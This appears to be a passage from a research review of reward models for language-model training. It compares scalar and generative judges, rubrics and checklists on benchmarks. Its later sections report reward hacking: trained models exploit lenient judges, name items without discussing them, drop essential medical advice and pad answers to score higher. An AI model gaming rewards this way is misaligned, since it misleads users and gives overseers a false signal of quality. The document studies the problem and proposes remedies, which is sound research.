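One of the paper's examples shows the effect on the spread between scores. The prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and both responses are acceptable sentences about a forest. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scores them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scores them 97.3 and 96.6. Because this example was selected for the paper, it doesn't show how often reward models make this mistake.

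### Models that write an assessment first

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a winner. It can work from a supplied rubric or write its own criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt with one or more responses, writes its own principles for judging them, critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10.

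A preliminary test suggested that good principles help but are hard to write. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with principles it wrote, and 68.0 with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles (76.1 without, 75.9 with) and only a little from the filtered ones (77.8). The filter kept principles that had led to correct scores, so part of its benefit may come from using the correct answers to select them.

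DeepSeek trained the model in two stages. In the first, existing models wrote several assessments of each set of responses. The researchers discarded assessments whose scores disagreed with the human label, along with cases where every assessment agreed with it, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, an assessment received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. For a single response with a human rating, the score had to match that rating to receive +1.

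When the second stage trains on comparisons, the model still learns mostly how to rank responses, since scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 9 and 2. It learns what a particular score means only from individually rated responses, though the written principles may still produce sensible gaps between scores.

Sampling several assessments and adding up their scores makes the grade more reliable. Each assessment may apply different principles, so the total combines several viewpoints. The total also has a finer scale, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 add up to a number between 32 and 320, which leaves fewer ties. Averaged over four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 with one assessment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. When a second reward model, trained to recognise poor assessments, discarded the worse half of the 32, the average rose to 72.8.

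Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, produces finer scores with less computation. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model does this. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on generated videos. Without criteria, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave most videos similar, high scores. A rubric raised the standard deviation of its averaged ratings from 0.26 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. But when the model wrote its ratings as text, two thirds of the pairs tied even with a rubric.

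### Generative and scalar models on the same data

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same 27-billion-parameter base, using all the training data that suited it.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Generative, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
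| Generative, 32 assessments with filtering | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The generative model has the higher average score, but the Bradley–Terry model scores higher on both PPE tests, even when the generative model uses 32 assessments. The Bradley–Terry model's largest lead is on PPE Correctness, which tests how well a model recognises correct answers. Most of the generative model's advantage comes from RMB.

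NVIDIA found a different pattern. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains about 40,000 comparisons, with preference strengths, from more than 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees, software engineers and speakers of 13 languages other than English. NVIDIA trained both kinds of model on these data and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The first four columns are categories of RM-Bench.

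| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative, one assessment | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Generative, 32 assessments | 74.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 78.6 |

With one assessment, the generative model's lead on RM-Bench comes entirely from mathematics and code. A likely reason is the base model. NVIDIA first tried to train a generative model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the Bradley–Terry version. When this failed, it used a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. The comparison therefore holds the preference data constant but not the model's skill at mathematics. That difference could also explain why the generative model was better at recognising correct answers here but worse in DeepSeek's experiment.

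The gap narrows further if developers can choose their training data. Bradley–Terry models scored highest when trained on parts of the dataset, reaching 82.4 on RM-Bench with the multilingual part and 73.7 on JudgeBench with the English parts. The best generative models with one assessment reached 84.2 and 75.1 on the same benchmarks. On ordinary chat, the multilingual Bradley–Terry model scored 86.2, nine points more than its generative counterpart.

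### When the generative model supplies the reward

A reward model that judges responses better does not necessarily provide a better reward for training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest matched test, also using the HelpSteer3 comparisons. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same Llama base models, then used each with GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but this lead mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning.

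Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of turning a verdict into a number. The generative model compares a response with a reference response, and the reward is the probability it assigns to preferring the new one. But once the model has written an argument for its verdict, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it no longer separates a narrow win from a clear one. They replaced it with the number of comparisons a response wins, either against the other responses in its group or against a fixed set of reference responses. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models for runs in which the trained model reasoned before answering.

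| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins over reference responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

The scalar model beat the usual generative reward on three of the five benchmarks. Counting wins put the generative model ahead on all five.

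This complicates the argument that rewards need a spread suited to the prompt. If the judge's comparisons are consistent, eight responses to any prompt win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons within their group. Every prompt then gets the same evenly spaced rewards, as under reward collapse, yet training worked better than with scalar scores. Win counts within a group reflect only rank, although Wang and colleagues say they reflect the size of differences in quality. When responses are instead compared with reference responses, the spread of win counts can vary with the prompt, since eight equally good answers would beat about the same number of references. Using references did slightly better in the table, though with 3-billion-parameter reward models neither method was consistently better.

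The main comparison used the scalar model's scores without converting them into win counts, so the conversion may account for some of the gain. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which the scalar model did not have.

### What a rubric adds to the same judge

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with direct ratings by a judge model, not with trained scalar reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

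| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric alone raised the score by 8.1 points, and a reference answer alone raised it by about as much, 7.8. Using both raised it by 12.0, less than the sum of the two gains, so their benefits partly overlap. Generated rubrics did as well as rubrics written by physicians.

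HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics an advantage. In a separate experiment, models trained with rubrics on science questions also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that needs no rubric. Their scores were up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained with direct ratings. A fixed list of general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

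The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and then give a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than from the weighted sum. All three rubric rows of the table use this method. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights give more control but can be brittle.

### Checklists against scalar reward models

The checklist study compared its method with scalar reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated two responses to each WildChat prompt, and the researchers used each method to pick the better one. They then kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained the same model on them with DPO.

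| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

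IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response obeys explicit instructions, and the checklist did best on all three. (The FollowBench figure counts a response only if it meets every constraint.) Skywork did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which contain more general requests. The paper's title holds for following detailed instructions but not for general quality. The same judge did much worse without a checklist, which is good evidence that the written criteria helped.

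DPO uses only which response in each pair is preferred, so these gains come from choosing better winners and better pairs to train on. The checklist helped even though it was less accurate on RewardBench, where it scored 71.4 on safety, compared with 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM.

### Judges that accept too much

When a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, it rewards the model for something the model didn't do, and training makes such mistakes more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) and comparing the judges' decisions with those of a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts,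 compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the stronger one.

During training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the model's judge newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while they kept rising under the stronger judge.

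Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated something it only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first problem, but not the others.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training. Their gains on an independent multiple-choice test suggest that training with a weak judge can still improve a model, but the results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest stopping early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. It measures the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to its own rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. When training stops narrowing this gap, the panel's ratings of the model have usually stopped improving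 too.

### Satisfying the letter of the rubric

Even a perfect judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the stronger judge. Frontier models judging with the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

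The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things a response should contain, and under 9% on checking accuracy or avoiding something. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The model learned to write long answers full of claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Each setting also had only one training run.

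*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum causes much of the decline in answer quality, because easy points can make up for a missing essential. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, in which physicians described what makes a response appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

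The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore increase its reward by dropping important advice and naming more relevant items without discussing them.

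Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has three criteria about urgent care and two about comfort, all with a weight of 1. An answer that omits only the advice on when to seek emergency care scores 4/5, or 0.8, under the plain sum. With the three urgent-care criteria in one group, it scores 2/5, or 0.4. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the response would delay urgent care.

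Training with this reward raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, with a score of 35.0 on the detailed criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' preference for a single overall rating. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. The way a reward combines its criteria therefore matters a great deal, but no version got back to the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute that high score to cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed criteria required. A language model, not a physician, applied both sets of criteria.

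The harm from rubric training depends on the subject. Two judges without rubrics compared the rubric-trained model with the original in four areas. They preferred the original 66% and 94% of the time in medicine, 24% and 45% in dialogue, and 0% and 1% in writing. In science they disagreed sharply, at 1% and 90%, which is a reason not to treat one model's overall verdict as the truth. Rubrics may work better for writing because leaving out one element of a story is rarely dangerous.

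Developers can also change the rubric during or before training. The checklist researchers found early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excess material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) checks a rubric for defects and repairs them before training begins.

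Criteria are also hard to write without a good answer to work from. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studies virtual try-on, in which a model generates an image of a person wearing a particular garment. No ideal image exists for this task. Asking the judge to list visible errors worked better than generating a rubric for each request, and took half as many judge calls.

### The price of a careful judge

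A generative reward model may write hundreds of words before it gives a score. NVIDIA estimates that a single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as one by an ordinary reward model, and making 32 assessments multiplies that by 32. In the checklist study, grading the responses took about four days on eight H100 processors, and training a model on the results took about three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half, but the results on harder instructions were less consistent.

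Small experiments can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run on 402 prompts whose judge calls cost about \$12, although the average rubric score began to fall after the third of five passes through the data. Large runs need far more judgements, and using a small judge to save money is risky. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 language models of up to 8 billion parameters that were not trained as judges. When these models rated responses one at a time, they picked the best of four only 17.3% of the time on average, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and much worse than a trained scalar model of that size would do.

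### What developers report using

In 2025, NVIDIA trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Bradley–Terry rewards because of cost, describing generative reward models as much less practical for reinforcement learning. Training with the reward model built on English comparisons raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with the multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8, even though that reward model had scored higher on RM-Bench. However, the two runs used different prompts, each taken from its own reward model's data. NVIDIA's later Nemotron-Cascade report also describes a reward model trained on plain comparisons.

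Automatically checkable rewards are now standard where answers can be tested definitively, as in DeepSeek's R1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that developers who use such rules for mathematics, logic and competitive programming still stress the need for human feedback elsewhere, for example on whether a story is engaging. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

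Ratings have replaced comparisons in at least one commercial system, the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. It is harder to tell from the studies above whether any production system uses rubrics. Researchers at Scale AI and Tencent ran some of those studies, but a company's research paper does not show which rewards the company uses to train its products. In its 2025 paper on generative reward models, DeepSeek tested them only as judges and left their use in reinforcement learning to future work.
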